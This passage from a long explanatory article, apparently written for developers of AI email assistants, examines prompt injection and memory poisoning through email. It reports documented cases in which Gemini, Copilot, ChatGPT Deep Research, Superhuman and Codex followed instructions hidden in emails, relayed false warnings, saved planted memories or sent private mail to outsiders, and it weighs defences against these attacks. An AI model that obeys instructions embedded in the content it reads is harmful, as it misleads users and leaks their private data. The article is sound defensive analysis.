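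price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

Here *g* is the extra price in per cent, and *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the more expensive product. The products were otherwise matched, and each appeared first equally often. The study covered 113,472 trials, with headphones and coffee machines. These are some of the results for headphones:

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
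|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact | 2.0% | 0% |
| "A popular choice" | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Best seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Recommended by experts in the field | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (against: one in ten returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% |

If the headphone results also held for coats, GPT-4o would choose an expert-recommended coat at about $240 half the time, even if the same coat cost $200 elsewhere. Claude Sonnet would accept almost no price increase. The recommendation may still have affected Claude, because a low figure can also come from strong sensitivity to price. When audio experts recommended a coffee machine, the same sentence offset a price increase of only 1.9 per cent for GPT-4o.

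Preferring a best seller isn't necessarily a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues treated every sentence as true, and a product that 10,000 people have bought may well be better. The last row of the table is more worrying, because its two sentences contain the same fact. In an email, the assistant also usually has only the shop's word that a product is a best seller.

All three studies used simplified choices, and most of the models they tested are now old, but the studies are still a good reason not to let a model compare advertisements in the sellers' own words. The software can first extract the price, conditions and deadline from each email into the same form and leave out the praise. It can also run the comparison twice, with the emails in a different order the second time, and treat the offers as tied if the answer changes. Asking the model to ignore order isn't enough, because the effect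 of position remained when Allouah and colleagues tried this.

A stated preference works better. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When they told the models that the user valued experts highly, the models followed the recommendation almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. An assistant that doesn't know what the user cares about should therefore ask, or show the offers side by side without recommending one.

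### False warnings in Gemini and Copilot

A researcher submitted the July 2025 Gemini demonstration, with its false warning and phone number, to 0din, Mozilla's programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI products. In IT Brew's *In summary*, a Google spokesman said the company was continually strengthening its defences, partly by training its models on simulated attacks. He said he hadn't seen criminals use the technique.

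Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google said Gemini also removes suspicious links from summaries and asks for confirmation before some actions, such as deleting tasks. Removing links wouldn't have stopped this demonstration, because the customer was supposed to call a phone number.

Kev Breen, a researcher at the security company Immersive, repeated the attack on 15 July and it still worked. But Gemini's answer began with "This email includes a hidden warning in the signature." That sentence attributes the warning to the email, which gives a careful reader a reason to doubt it, though a hurried reader might still call.

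*Co-Pilot, Disengage Autophish*, a later report from the security company Permiso, compares three ways of summarising an email with Microsoft's Copilot: the Summarize button in Outlook, the chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. When the email contained an obvious injected instruction, Outlook's button refused to summarise it. When the researchers added more ordinary business text, the button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes let parts of the injected text through. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but followed the injected instruction in some mail programs. Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's text at the end, which in one test was a false security alert with a link.

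Permiso published examples but no success rates, so its ranking of the three is only a rough guide. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour in January 2026 and finished distributing its fixes on 11 March, the day before Permiso published. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the researchers said their findings don't indicate widespread attacks. The comparison is still useful to developers because it shows that testing one button doesn't cover another with the same name. Customers are unlikely to know the difference, and if one button refuses to summarise a message, they may try the next.

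Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails, but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries." This is likely because readers can judge an email by its sender's address, spelling and layout, but a summary replaces these with the provider's clean text, in the same window where the provider might display a real warning. Readers also have reason to trust a summary they asked for, from a tool their employer may have recommended.

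Permiso didn't measure readers' trust, however. The San Diego experiment doesn't settle the question either, because its summaries differed from the reviews in content as well as in author. A proper test would show some people a false warning in an email and others the same warning in a summary, and count how many in each group act on it. Until someone runs this test, it is sensible to design for readers who trust the summary more.

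### How to display the summary

Providers can reduce the harm of a wrong summary by changing what appears around it:

| Display choice | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put the sender's name beside each claim | Customers can see whose claim it is | Senders can choose a misleading name |
| Remove links and phone numbers | A false warning gives no quick way to respond | Customers must open the email to act |
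| Link each claim to its place in the email | Customers can check it in one step | Many won't |
| Don't summarise bulk mail | The assistant never repeats the advertisement | Long newsletters get no summary |

Naming the sender works well for the coat shop, but less well for a criminal who uses "Microsoft Security" as a display name. The summary "Microsoft Security writes that your account is at risk" would make the fraud more convincing. The software should therefore take the sender's name from the verified domain, or show the email address if it can't match the name to the domain. It should also never format anything the model writes like its own security warnings.

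Removing only suspicious links, as Google does, keeps the summary convenient but depends on recognising them. Removing all links is simpler and adds one click for the customer. Links can also leak information. In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot put recent internal messages into the attacker's link. Phone numbers should be removed too, since a summary rarely needs one and a customer who wants to call the shop can open the email.

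Microsoft's *Summarize emails with finance agents* describes a good way to point readers back to the original email. Each summary has three or four points, labelled with where the information appears in the body of the email. The software can also use such references to check claims. If it finds no visible passage supporting the bigger discount in version C, it can delete that claim before the customer sees it. Like other visibility checks, this would miss the forged thread in Forcepoint's September test.

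Access to the original email matters most when customers can delete it after reading only the summary. Salesforce notes that Yahoo's Catch Up lets people swipe to keep or delete an email after reading a short summary. If that summary mentions only the unsubscribe link, a customer may delete an important message from their bank. Showing the email's subject line and first words beside the summary would make this less likely.

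The best default for ordinary advertising is probably no summary. As Oracle points out, marketing copy is already condensed and most people scan the pictures, so a summary saves little time. The inbox can show the shop's subject line and preview, which customers recognise as advertising, and offer a summary on request. The shop then controls its preview again, and the email provider no longer puts the shop's claims into its own words.

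This default depends on sorting mail correctly, and a bank's fraud warning or an airline's cancellation notice can look like bulk mail because companies send thousands of them. If the classification is uncertain, the software should show the opening lines of the message unchanged.

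## Control what the assistant carries into later answers

Version D can influence what the assistant recommends when the customer asks about boots in January only if the coat shop's November request is in the model's context window again. This can happen in three ways: the request stays in the same conversation, the assistant saves it to memory, or the assistant retrieves the old email from the mailbox.

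### The three routes

The simplest way for an email to influence a later answer is through the same conversation. If the customer asks for a summary of the email and then asks about boots in the same chat, the software normally gives the model the earlier exchange along with the new question. That exchange may still include the shop's request, even if the summary never mentioned it.

Starting a new chat used to keep text from earlier chats out of the assistant's answers. But since February 2025, Gemini has been able to draw on relevant earlier chats (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). A chat from November can therefore supply text for an answer in January if nobody deletes it. Users can delete old chats or choose how long Google keeps them.

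The second route is memory. In some assistants, the model calls a tool to save an entry, while others use a separate program that reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. *Memory poisoning* means that an outsider gets an entry into the memory without the user's informed consent. Version D does this if the assistant saves an entry such as "prefers the coat shop", which looks like something the customer said and no longer shows that a shop wrote it.

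The third route is a search of the mailbox. The software typically turns the question and every email into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then puts the emails whose lists are closest to the question's into the context window. A question about boots may well bring back an email about winter coats, with the shop's request still in its footer.

| Route | What brings version D back in January | What the customer must delete |
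|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The customer continues the chat, or the assistant searches old chats | The chat |
| Memory | The software loads the saved preference | The memory entry |
| Mailbox | A search finds the November email | The email |

Deleting one of these leaves the other two in place. If a customer removes the odd preference from the assistant's memory, the assistant may pick up the coat shop's request again when it searches the mailbox.

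### AI recommendation poisoning

Companies already try to influence what AI assistants remember. In February 2026, Microsoft published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a study by its Defender security researchers. Over 60 days, they reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft named the practice *AI recommendation poisoning*.

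Most major assistants accept links that open a chat with a request already filled in. The companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Along with the summary request that users expected, the companies included an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In the most aggressive prompts, they told it to store whole passages of marketing copy.

The Decoder describes Microsoft's screenshot of the result, made with a fictitious website. The assistant had saved an entry under "Interests" saying that the site was the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Someone who found this entry months later would have little reason to suspect that it came from the website.

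Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free code package and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search-engine optimisation, means getting a website to rank higher in search results. Microsoft compares the practice to search poisoning, which manipulates search results to push a site upwards, and to adware, which installs itself on a device and keeps showing advertisements. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier likens it to SEO and expects it to become "big business". The comparison with adware seems closer, because a memory entry sits in one person's account and affects only that person's answers, whereas a manipulated search result is the same for everyone and the search company can correct it centrally.

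The study shows that companies are trying this, but not how often it works. Someone had to click each link, and Microsoft didn't report how many people did. Microsoft describes the buttons as a feature of websites and says that emails carried the links only "in some cases", even though it found the links in email traffic. It didn't measure how many assistants saved an entry or how long the entries affected answers. It notes only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The damage Microsoft describes, such as a company signing a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical.

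The buttons also bypass some of the defences described so far. Version D arrives inside an email, which the software can mark as untrusted, but the text behind a button arrives as the user's own message. A model trained to rank its sources will therefore give that text the user's authority. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that chats opened through such links should save nothing by default. Users would lose very little, since few people open a chat from a link to store a preference.

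Microsoft also lists hidden instructions in emails as a possible way to poison an assistant's memory, but the cases it observed used links. No published case appears to show the body text of a marketing email changing an assistant's memory when the assistant summarised the email. Version D is therefore still hypothetical as marketing, though researchers have shown that the technique works.

### Demonstrations on real assistants

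In February 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the memory route on Gemini in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Gemini generally refuses to use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it is processing untrusted text, but the document still influenced the next turn of the chat. When Rehberger gave an ordinary reply to a follow-up question, Gemini treated the reply as permission and saved several false facts, including that he was 102 years old. It later repeated that age when asked.

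Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of such attacks as low. Gemini displays a notice with a link whenever it saves something, which gives an attentive user a chance to undo it. Rehberger agreed that the attacks might be rare, but argued that the effect on one person could still be serious.

OpenAI had a stricter rule for ChatGPT, which couldn't use its memory in a chat that used a connected service such as Gmail. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that the rule didn't cover files the user shared directly. A shared file could still change the memory, and in one test the security company's researchers altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The rule was sensible, but it depended on how text reached ChatGPT, even though a file from a stranger deserves no more trust than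 an email from one.

Rehberger found several similar flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, including in its memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that Microsoft has patched them. According to a daily.dev summary of the talk, one lesson is that saving memories automatically without an audit log is dangerous.

Varonis, another security company, found a flaw that let a web page write to Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of it. According to Fame Systems, the memory entries survived password changes. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft partially fixed it in February 2026 and finished the fix on 18 August. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists both Copilot Personal and 365 Copilot as affected, but Hexnode notes that the published research identifies only Copilot Personal. Hexnode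 also notes that Varonis saw no evidence of real attacks.

The companies fixed all of these flaws except perhaps the one in Gemini, for which Rehberger reported no fix at the time. A demonstration shows that an attack was possible on one product at one time, but not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

### How often a planted entry works

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step separately. A planted entry changes a later answer only if the assistant saves it, recalls it and then uses it, so the overall chance is a product of three rates:

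P(answer changed) = P(saved) × P(recalled, if saved) × P(used, if recalled)

The researchers put false statements about the user into documents such as news articles, legal filings and financial transcripts. For 500 combinations of document and statement, the goal was to change the assistant's preferences, beliefs or manner in conversation. They compared a simple method, a fake user review at the end of the document, with text that another model had revised repeatedly until it worked. They then placed planted entries among harmless ones and started new conversations. These are the results for four of the six models, where the model saved its own memories and the later question was related to the entry:

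| Model | Simple text saved | Optimised text saved | Recalled | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the rates gives a combined rate of roughly 50 per cent for the optimised text (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) and 2 per cent for the simple text. For Gemini, the simple text alone gives about 47 per cent. These are rough estimates, because the researchers measured the steps on different samples. The researchers' own estimate of the combined rate for optimised text was 41 to 74 per cent, depending on the model.

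A polite request in a shop's footer is closer to the simple text than to the optimised one. Whether it succeeds seems to depend mostly on which assistant the customer uses, but it also depends on the memory software. When a separate program chose what to save, the simple text got through at most 5.4 per cent of the time with any model, while the optimised text still got through 13.6 to 86.4 per cent of the time.

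Commercial goals were among the easiest to plant. The assistants recalled the entry only 3 to 8 per cent of the time when the later question was unrelated to it. Somebody who asks for a soup recipe would therefore rarely hear about coats, but the coat shop only needs the assistant to recall its entry when the customer asks about clothes.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful texts on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. The assistants saved the planted entry in 22 to 24 of 25 cases. These figures confirm that the problem exists in real products, but they don't estimate how often it occurs, because the researchers picked texts that had already worked.

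In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the case closest to version D, in which a personal assistant that keeps a memory reads a single email in a simulated inbox. They counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant saved the false entry without telling the user and later acted on it. None of the five hand-written approaches succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plainest succeeded in 79 per cent of cases against Grok 4.1 Fast when the assistant checked the mail in the background.

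An attacking model trained for the purpose did far better. When the assistant worked in the background, the attacking model's emails succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases against GPT-5.4 and 71.4 per cent against Sonnet 4.6. When the user was present in the chat, the rates were 75 and 48.2 per cent. The test started with the email already in the inbox, so it left out spam filters, and it involved no real users. Most marketers wouldn't train such a model, but the makers of ready-made tools might.

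Neither study measured how far a planted entry shifts a recommendation, as Allouah and colleagues did for a rewritten product description. One scenario in *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes close. An agent running on Sonnet 4.6 read a seller's marketplace listing and saved a claim from it about which source to trust. In a later session, it used the seller's preferred source instead of the correct one in 18 of 30 trials. The researchers designed the listing as an attack, and 30 trials of one scenario are only weak evidence about shops in general.

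The design of the memory matters too. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that planted text reached later tasks in all five memory systems it compared, but to very different degrees. One of them, Mem0, saved only 61 per cent of the planted entries, possibly because it uses a model to condense each conversation into facts, losing some of the wording.

### Old emails in search results

An email in the mailbox affects a later answer only if the search finds it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that many earlier experiments skipped this step by giving the malicious text directly to the model. They tested the search on 11 standard document collections. Ordinary malicious text never appeared among the results for natural questions, because genuine documents were more relevant. Text that the researchers designed to be found almost always appeared, and the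 defences they tested didn't reliably keep it out.

The first result is less reassuring for version D than it looks. The malicious text in the study was unrelated to the questions, so the search was unlikely to return it. But the coat shop's email is about winter clothing, so a search for boots may return it, along with the request in its footer, even if the shop did nothing to manipulate the search. A shop that emails every week also has many more chances to appear in the results than one that emails twice a year.

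### What the controls cost

Memory is useful because the assistant saves and recalls information without being asked, but this also makes memory easy to poison, so every control sacrifices some convenience. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the design choices that help an agent with long tasks, such as saving and recalling a lot, also give attackers more opportunities.

The simplest control is to tell the model not to save anything from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple instruction to do this stopped the attack completely on Gemini but hardly affected GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6 per cent of the planted entries. An automatically improved instruction reduced this to 1.2 per cent, or 15.2 per cent when the attack text was adapted to the instruction. With Kimi-K2.6, adapting the text raised the rate from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent. Legitimate requests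 to save something still worked. An instruction is worth adding, but developers also need controls that don't depend on the model following instructions.

| Control | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Save nothing while untrusted text is in context | Customers can't save useful facts from their mail | Text that the rule overlooks |
| Ask the user to approve each entry | Interruptions | Hasty approval, and no user present in the background |
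| Label each entry with its source | Slower answers and more software to build | Later steps may ignore the label |
| Let entries expire | Customers have to repeat real preferences | A weekly newsletter can renew the entry |
| Show a list of entries | The customer's time | Few people will look |

**Saving nothing while untrusted text is present** is the strictest of these. The software can enforce it without relying on the model, by disabling the memory tool as soon as an email enters the chat. Rehberger's demonstration shows that the tool has to stay disabled for the rest of the chat, not just while the model reads the email. The rule must also cover shared files, web pages and attachments. If a separate program writes the memories, it should receive only what the user typed, because a summary of an email can also contain the sender's request.

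The drawback is serious for an email assistant, since nearly every chat contains email. If a customer asked it to remember the new dentist's address from a message, it would refuse. The software could instead open a small form, outside the model, where the customer types or pastes the address. That takes a few seconds, and most people rarely save facts from their mail.

**User approval** lets the customer keep such facts. It works best if the software writes the question and shows the exact entry and its source. Most customers would decline a question such as "Save 'prefers the coat shop'? Source: an email from the coat shop, 12 November." If the model writes the question, the shop's email may influence how it describes the entry.

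An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the notice shouldn't come from the model. They added a sentence to the user's request asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 in the same assistant, the share of fully successful attacks fell from 75 to 1.8 per cent, mostly because the assistant revealed what it had saved. But the assistant still saved the false entry in 68 per cent of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and remove the entry. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded in 23 per cent of cases. A program that displays every new entry would be more reliable than either model.

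In its June account of how it protects Copilot's memory, Microsoft (2026) notes that assistants usually save memories at a different time from the conversation, which disrupts the usual ways of asking a person for approval. Because the user may be absent when a memory is saved, the software can hold such entries in a queue and leave them out of answers until the user approves them. A long queue will tempt people to approve everything at once, so the assistant should propose few entries.

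Microsoft 365 Copilot scans content for injected instructions before saving it and checks whether an explicit save matches what the user wanted. The second check should catch version D, because a customer who asked for a summary didn't ask to store a preference. It would be less likely to catch the buttons Microsoft found in February, which put the request to remember the company in the user's own message. Microsoft hasn't published success rates for either check.

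**Provenance labels** address the step where the assistant records the shop's wish as the customer's preference. A provenance label records where a piece of text came from and stays with the text through later steps. With this label, the entry would read "the coat shop asked to be preferred", which is true and harmless.

Ma and colleagues built ZoneClaw around this idea. The system divides memory into three zones: fixed rules from the user, trusted entries, and untrusted claims with their sources. One process reads outside text and can write only to the untrusted zone. The processes that plan and carry out tasks can read only the rules and trusted entries. A fourth process, the gatekeeper, moves a claim into the trusted zone only if existing rules or trusted entries support it. Version D would stay in the untrusted zone unless the customer had already said they liked the shop.

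Across four scenarios and four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 of 480, and the agents completed the user's task in 458 of 480 trials. On Sonnet 4.6, four other defences each failed badly in at least some scenarios. ZoneClaw also used fewer tokens than those defences, though handing work from one process to the next made it slower.

Labels without a gatekeeper did much worse. When the researchers kept the zones but copied every claim into the trusted one, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded, compared with 50 of 60 with no defence and none with the full system. In scenarios where an attack added an unwanted action to the user's task, the agents also completed fewer tasks than with no defence. The researchers explain that the agents mistook unchecked claims for approved ones. A developer who stores the source of each entry but lets the model decide how to treat it may therefore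 gain little.

The evidence for ZoneClaw is limited. Only two of the attacks took its design into account, both in a single scenario. None of the 30 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. A gatekeeper that checks whether new information is supported by what the user has already stored may also hold back true information, such as a dentist's new phone number, until the user confirms it.

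**Expiry** limits how long a planted entry can do harm. No published test seems to have measured this effect directly. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a related question, whether a planted entry loses its effect as other memories accumulate. Increasing the number of stored records from 50 to 500 lowered the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, to about 39 to 44 per cent. Developers therefore can't count on old entries becoming harmless by themselves.

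Entries that the user typed can stay until the user removes them, because an assistant that forgets a nut allergy after 90 days is dangerous. Anything derived from mail can expire after a few weeks, or on the date the offer ends, and receiving another copy of the same newsletter shouldn't extend that limit.

**A visible list of entries** is the minimum, and major assistants already offer one. It takes the developer little work and lets a suspicious customer check it. But in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is several menus deep in the settings, and a planted entry can look just like a real preference. Showing the source and date beside each entry would make the one from the coat shop easy to spot. The assistant could also list the memories it used beneath an answer, so the customer sees "prefers the coat shop" when it affects a recommendation.

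Relying on the model to clean up its own memory doesn't seem to work. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a University of Washington study of coding agents in which the most capable models refused to carry out planted instructions but left them in the memory files, where the model would encounter them again in the next session.

### A default for email assistants

An assistant that mainly summarises mail should by default create preferences only from what the user types, and ask for approval before saving any other fact. This follows from the rule that senders can make requests but only the user can authorise them. An assistant that needs to learn from mail on its own, for example to track a project, should store claims from mail separately with their sources and check them before acting on them.

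None of this affects the other two routes. To keep an email out of the rest of a conversation, the software can write the summary in a separate session and pass on only that summary, preferably as a filled-in form. The software then has to reload the email to answer a follow-up question about it, which takes a little longer.

Before searching the mailbox, the assistant can distinguish questions about the customer's mail from questions about the world. Answering "Where should I buy boots?" doesn't require searching old advertisements, so the software can leave out promotional mail unless the customer asks for it. The customer may miss a useful coupon, but the assistant can offer to look for one. If the customer asks which shops have sent emails about boots, the assistant should show the date of each email it found and a link to it.

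## Limit what the assistant can do after reading

If version D steers an assistant that can only write text, the customer gets a biased answer but can ignore it. The same request does more harm when the assistant has tools. An assistant that can buy things might order boots from the coat shop, one that can change settings might create an inbox rule that hides rival shops' mail, and one that can send mail might tell the shop what the customer paid elsewhere. Developers of ordinary software limit such damage by giving a program only the access its task requires, a principle called *least privilege*.

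Leaks are probably the most serious risk, because a mailbox contains things like bank letters and medical results. A stranger's message can cause a leak if the assistant reads it together with private mail and can also send data out. Web addresses can contain text, so even an assistant without an email tool can send data to whoever runs a server by opening a link or loading a picture.

### EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and two cases from 2026

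In 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider's email could make Copilot retrieve other information from the recipient's organisation and send it to the outsider, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish database of software flaws, lists as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

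ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a report. If a user had connected Gmail and asked for a report on their inbox, one email from an attacker could make the agent send the attacker private data from other messages. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so security software at the user's workplace couldn't detect the leak. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware hadn't seen anyone exploit it.

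In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, which describes a user of the email program Superhuman who asked for a summary of recent mail. Instructions in one unopened message made the assistant send an outsider the full text of several other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. In another test, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Superhuman disabled the affected features on the next working day and released its last fixes in January. PromptArmor notes that the attack would also have worked with the instructions in plain view, so a filter for hidden text wouldn't have been enough.

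In April 2026, PromptArmor reported the same kind of leak in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which had recently gained features for everyday work such as sorting email. OpenAI has since fixed the leak, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. The users of Deep Research, Superhuman and Codex had only wanted help reading their mail and hadn't asked the assistant to send anything.

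### Read-only access

The simplest limit is to give the assistant no tools that change or send anything. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector that lets AI assistants use Proton Mail and has three settings. "Readonly" includes no tool that can alter mail or files, "organise" adds filing, labelling and drafting, and "full" adds the five tools that send mail. Considus leaves the sending tools out of the lower settings, so the model has no information about them. If the software offered the tools and then refused to run them, the refusal would become part of the conversation, and an attacker could argue against it in an email.

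Considus gives no test results, but a model can't call a tool that the software doesn't contain. The drawback is that the customer has to send every reply. This doesn't matter if the assistant only summarises advertisements.

The Superhuman case shows that "read-only" has to cover the web as well as the mailbox. A summariser shouldn't open links, and the program that displays its answer shouldn't load pictures from outside servers. Without these restrictions, an assistant that can't send email can still leak it.

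### Ask the user before each action

An assistant that does more than summarize can show the user each consequential action and wait for approval. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) compare several designs for an email and calendar assistant but don't measure how well they work. They consider approval a small burden on a computer, where the user expects to review a draft anyway, and a much larger one on a voice device. They advise requiring approval even for mail to colleagues. Such mail doesn't leak anything outside the company, but a forged request that seems to come from a trusted colleague can do other damage.

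Approval only works if nothing happens before the user agrees. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a flaw, since repaired, in which the note-taking program Notion saved the AI's edits before the user approved them, which was enough to leak data. The model also must not be able to approve its own actions. In Considus' connector, the assistant sets a marker to confirm that it has shown the user the message, but a model thoroughly misled by an email could set the marker without asking the user. Considus therefore says the confirmation can slow an attack but can't be relied on to stop it.

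People who see many requests may also start approving them without reading, a problem called *confirmation fatigue*. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on this problem and counts how often an agent would have to ask for approval in AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 everyday tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. An agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run. It completed only 24.3 per cent of the tasks without asking.

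Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would notice and stop every attack, so their results show the burden of approval but not how well it protects users. Measuring that protection would require watching real people approve and reject requests over several weeks.

It makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or notice, such as sending, buying, permanently deleting and creating inbox rules. The five-email threshold in Outlook's Copilot is a poor measure of harm, because a single rule could hide a bank's warnings for months.

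### Fix the plan before reading

An assistant can also decide what to do before it reads any mail from strangers. Suppose a customer asks it to send this week's clothing offers to their sister. From this request alone, the model can write a plan to find the advertisements, summarise them and send the summary. The software then carries out these steps and no others. Version D can't add a purchase, because the plan doesn't contain one, but it can still affect the summary the sister receives.

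Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' mail should rarely determine which steps it takes. The plan does need some flexibility. For example, if the user wants to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to look up who they are before it knows how many messages to send.

A looser version restricts only which tools the assistant can use. The model picks the tools it needs for the user's request, and the software disables the rest. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested this on AgentDojo with three open models. The strongest attack succeeded in 22 to 30 per cent of cases without a defence and 6 to 8 per cent with the shorter tool list. When there was no attack, the shorter list slightly raised one model's task completion rate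 and lowered the other two's by 5 and 11 percentage points. The method adds little overhead, but it can't help when the user's request needs the same tool as the attack. For example, an assistant that has to email the customer's sister needs the tool for sending mail, which an attack could also use.

A much stricter version keeps the acting model from seeing any untrusted text. The model receives only names for tool results, such as "email 1", which it can pass from one tool to the next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, found that no real attack on AgentDojo succeeded against such an agent. But average task completion across the four settings fell from 84 to 47 per cent with GPT-4o, partly because the agent couldn't do anything that depended on the content of a message.

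### Let a model without tools fill in a form

Many requests depend on the email's content. For these, one model can read the email without access to any tools and pass data to a second model, which has tools but never sees the email. Willison proposed this division in 2023. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the first model can pass on only certain types of data, excluding free text.

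A field's type limits how much information a sender can pass through it. A yes-or-no field carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight message types carries at most three. Free text has no such limit and can contain a whole instruction.

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to put the end dates of this week's sales in their calendar, and the coat shop has sent its usual offer as version D. A developer could use this form:

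| Field | Permitted values | Result for version D |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Verified domain, which the software fills in | The coat shop's domain |
| Kind of message | Advertisement, bill, appointment, personal, other | Advertisement |
| Product | A fixed list of categories | Coats |
| Discount | Whole number from 0 to 100 | 20 |
| End date | A date | Sunday |
| Exclusions | Yes or no | Yes |
| Request to be the preferred shop | No such field | Blocked |

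The acting model receives the first six values and creates a calendar entry for Sunday. The shop's request doesn't reach it, so the request can't trigger a purchase or a memory entry. If the customer wants to know the exclusions, the software can show them the sentence from the email without giving it to the acting model.

The form only works if its fields cannot carry the request. A free-text "notes" field would let it through. A yes-or-no field for "important to the user" would also be risky, because the request might lead the reading model to answer yes. Factual fields are safer than fields that require a judgement.

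The design can also handle tasks in which the next step depends on the mail. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the assistant to add any meeting requested by email to the calendar. The acting model first sends a query about whether the mail contains such a request and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the details, and the software adds them to the calendar without showing them to the acting model.

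Yu and colleagues use a related method called *tool-result parsing*. Before the assistant calls a tool, the model specifies what data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits. An age, for example, must lie between 0 and 120. A model then extracts only the matching data from the result. A second check shows the text to the model and removes any passages that trigger a tool call.

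With both steps, the strongest attack succeeded in at most about 0.5 per cent of cases. The paper's averages are lower, but they include trials without an attack, in which the rate is zero by definition. Task completion without an attack also fell sharply. In the better of the two orders for each model, it dropped from 62 to 48 per cent, from 49 to 29 per cent and from 84 to 45 per cent. Yu and colleagues call the method's usefulness "competitive", which fits its results during attacks better than its results without them. The method also relies on a model to enforce the format, although ordinary software would do this more reliably for simple formats such as dates.

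Yu and colleagues acknowledge that summaries are a problem for every variant of this design, because the model needs the whole email to summarise it. Their second check detects only tool calls. Version C contains no instruction to make one, so its false discount would pass.

### Track where each value came from

The most elaborate designs record the origin of every piece of data and check it before each action. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it works in four steps:

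1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, without tools, processes any untrusted text that the program needs.
3. The software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against fixed rules and allows or denies the call.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed, uses similar labels. Anything that the software derives from trusted and untrusted data together counts as untrusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read all of the sources:

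readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

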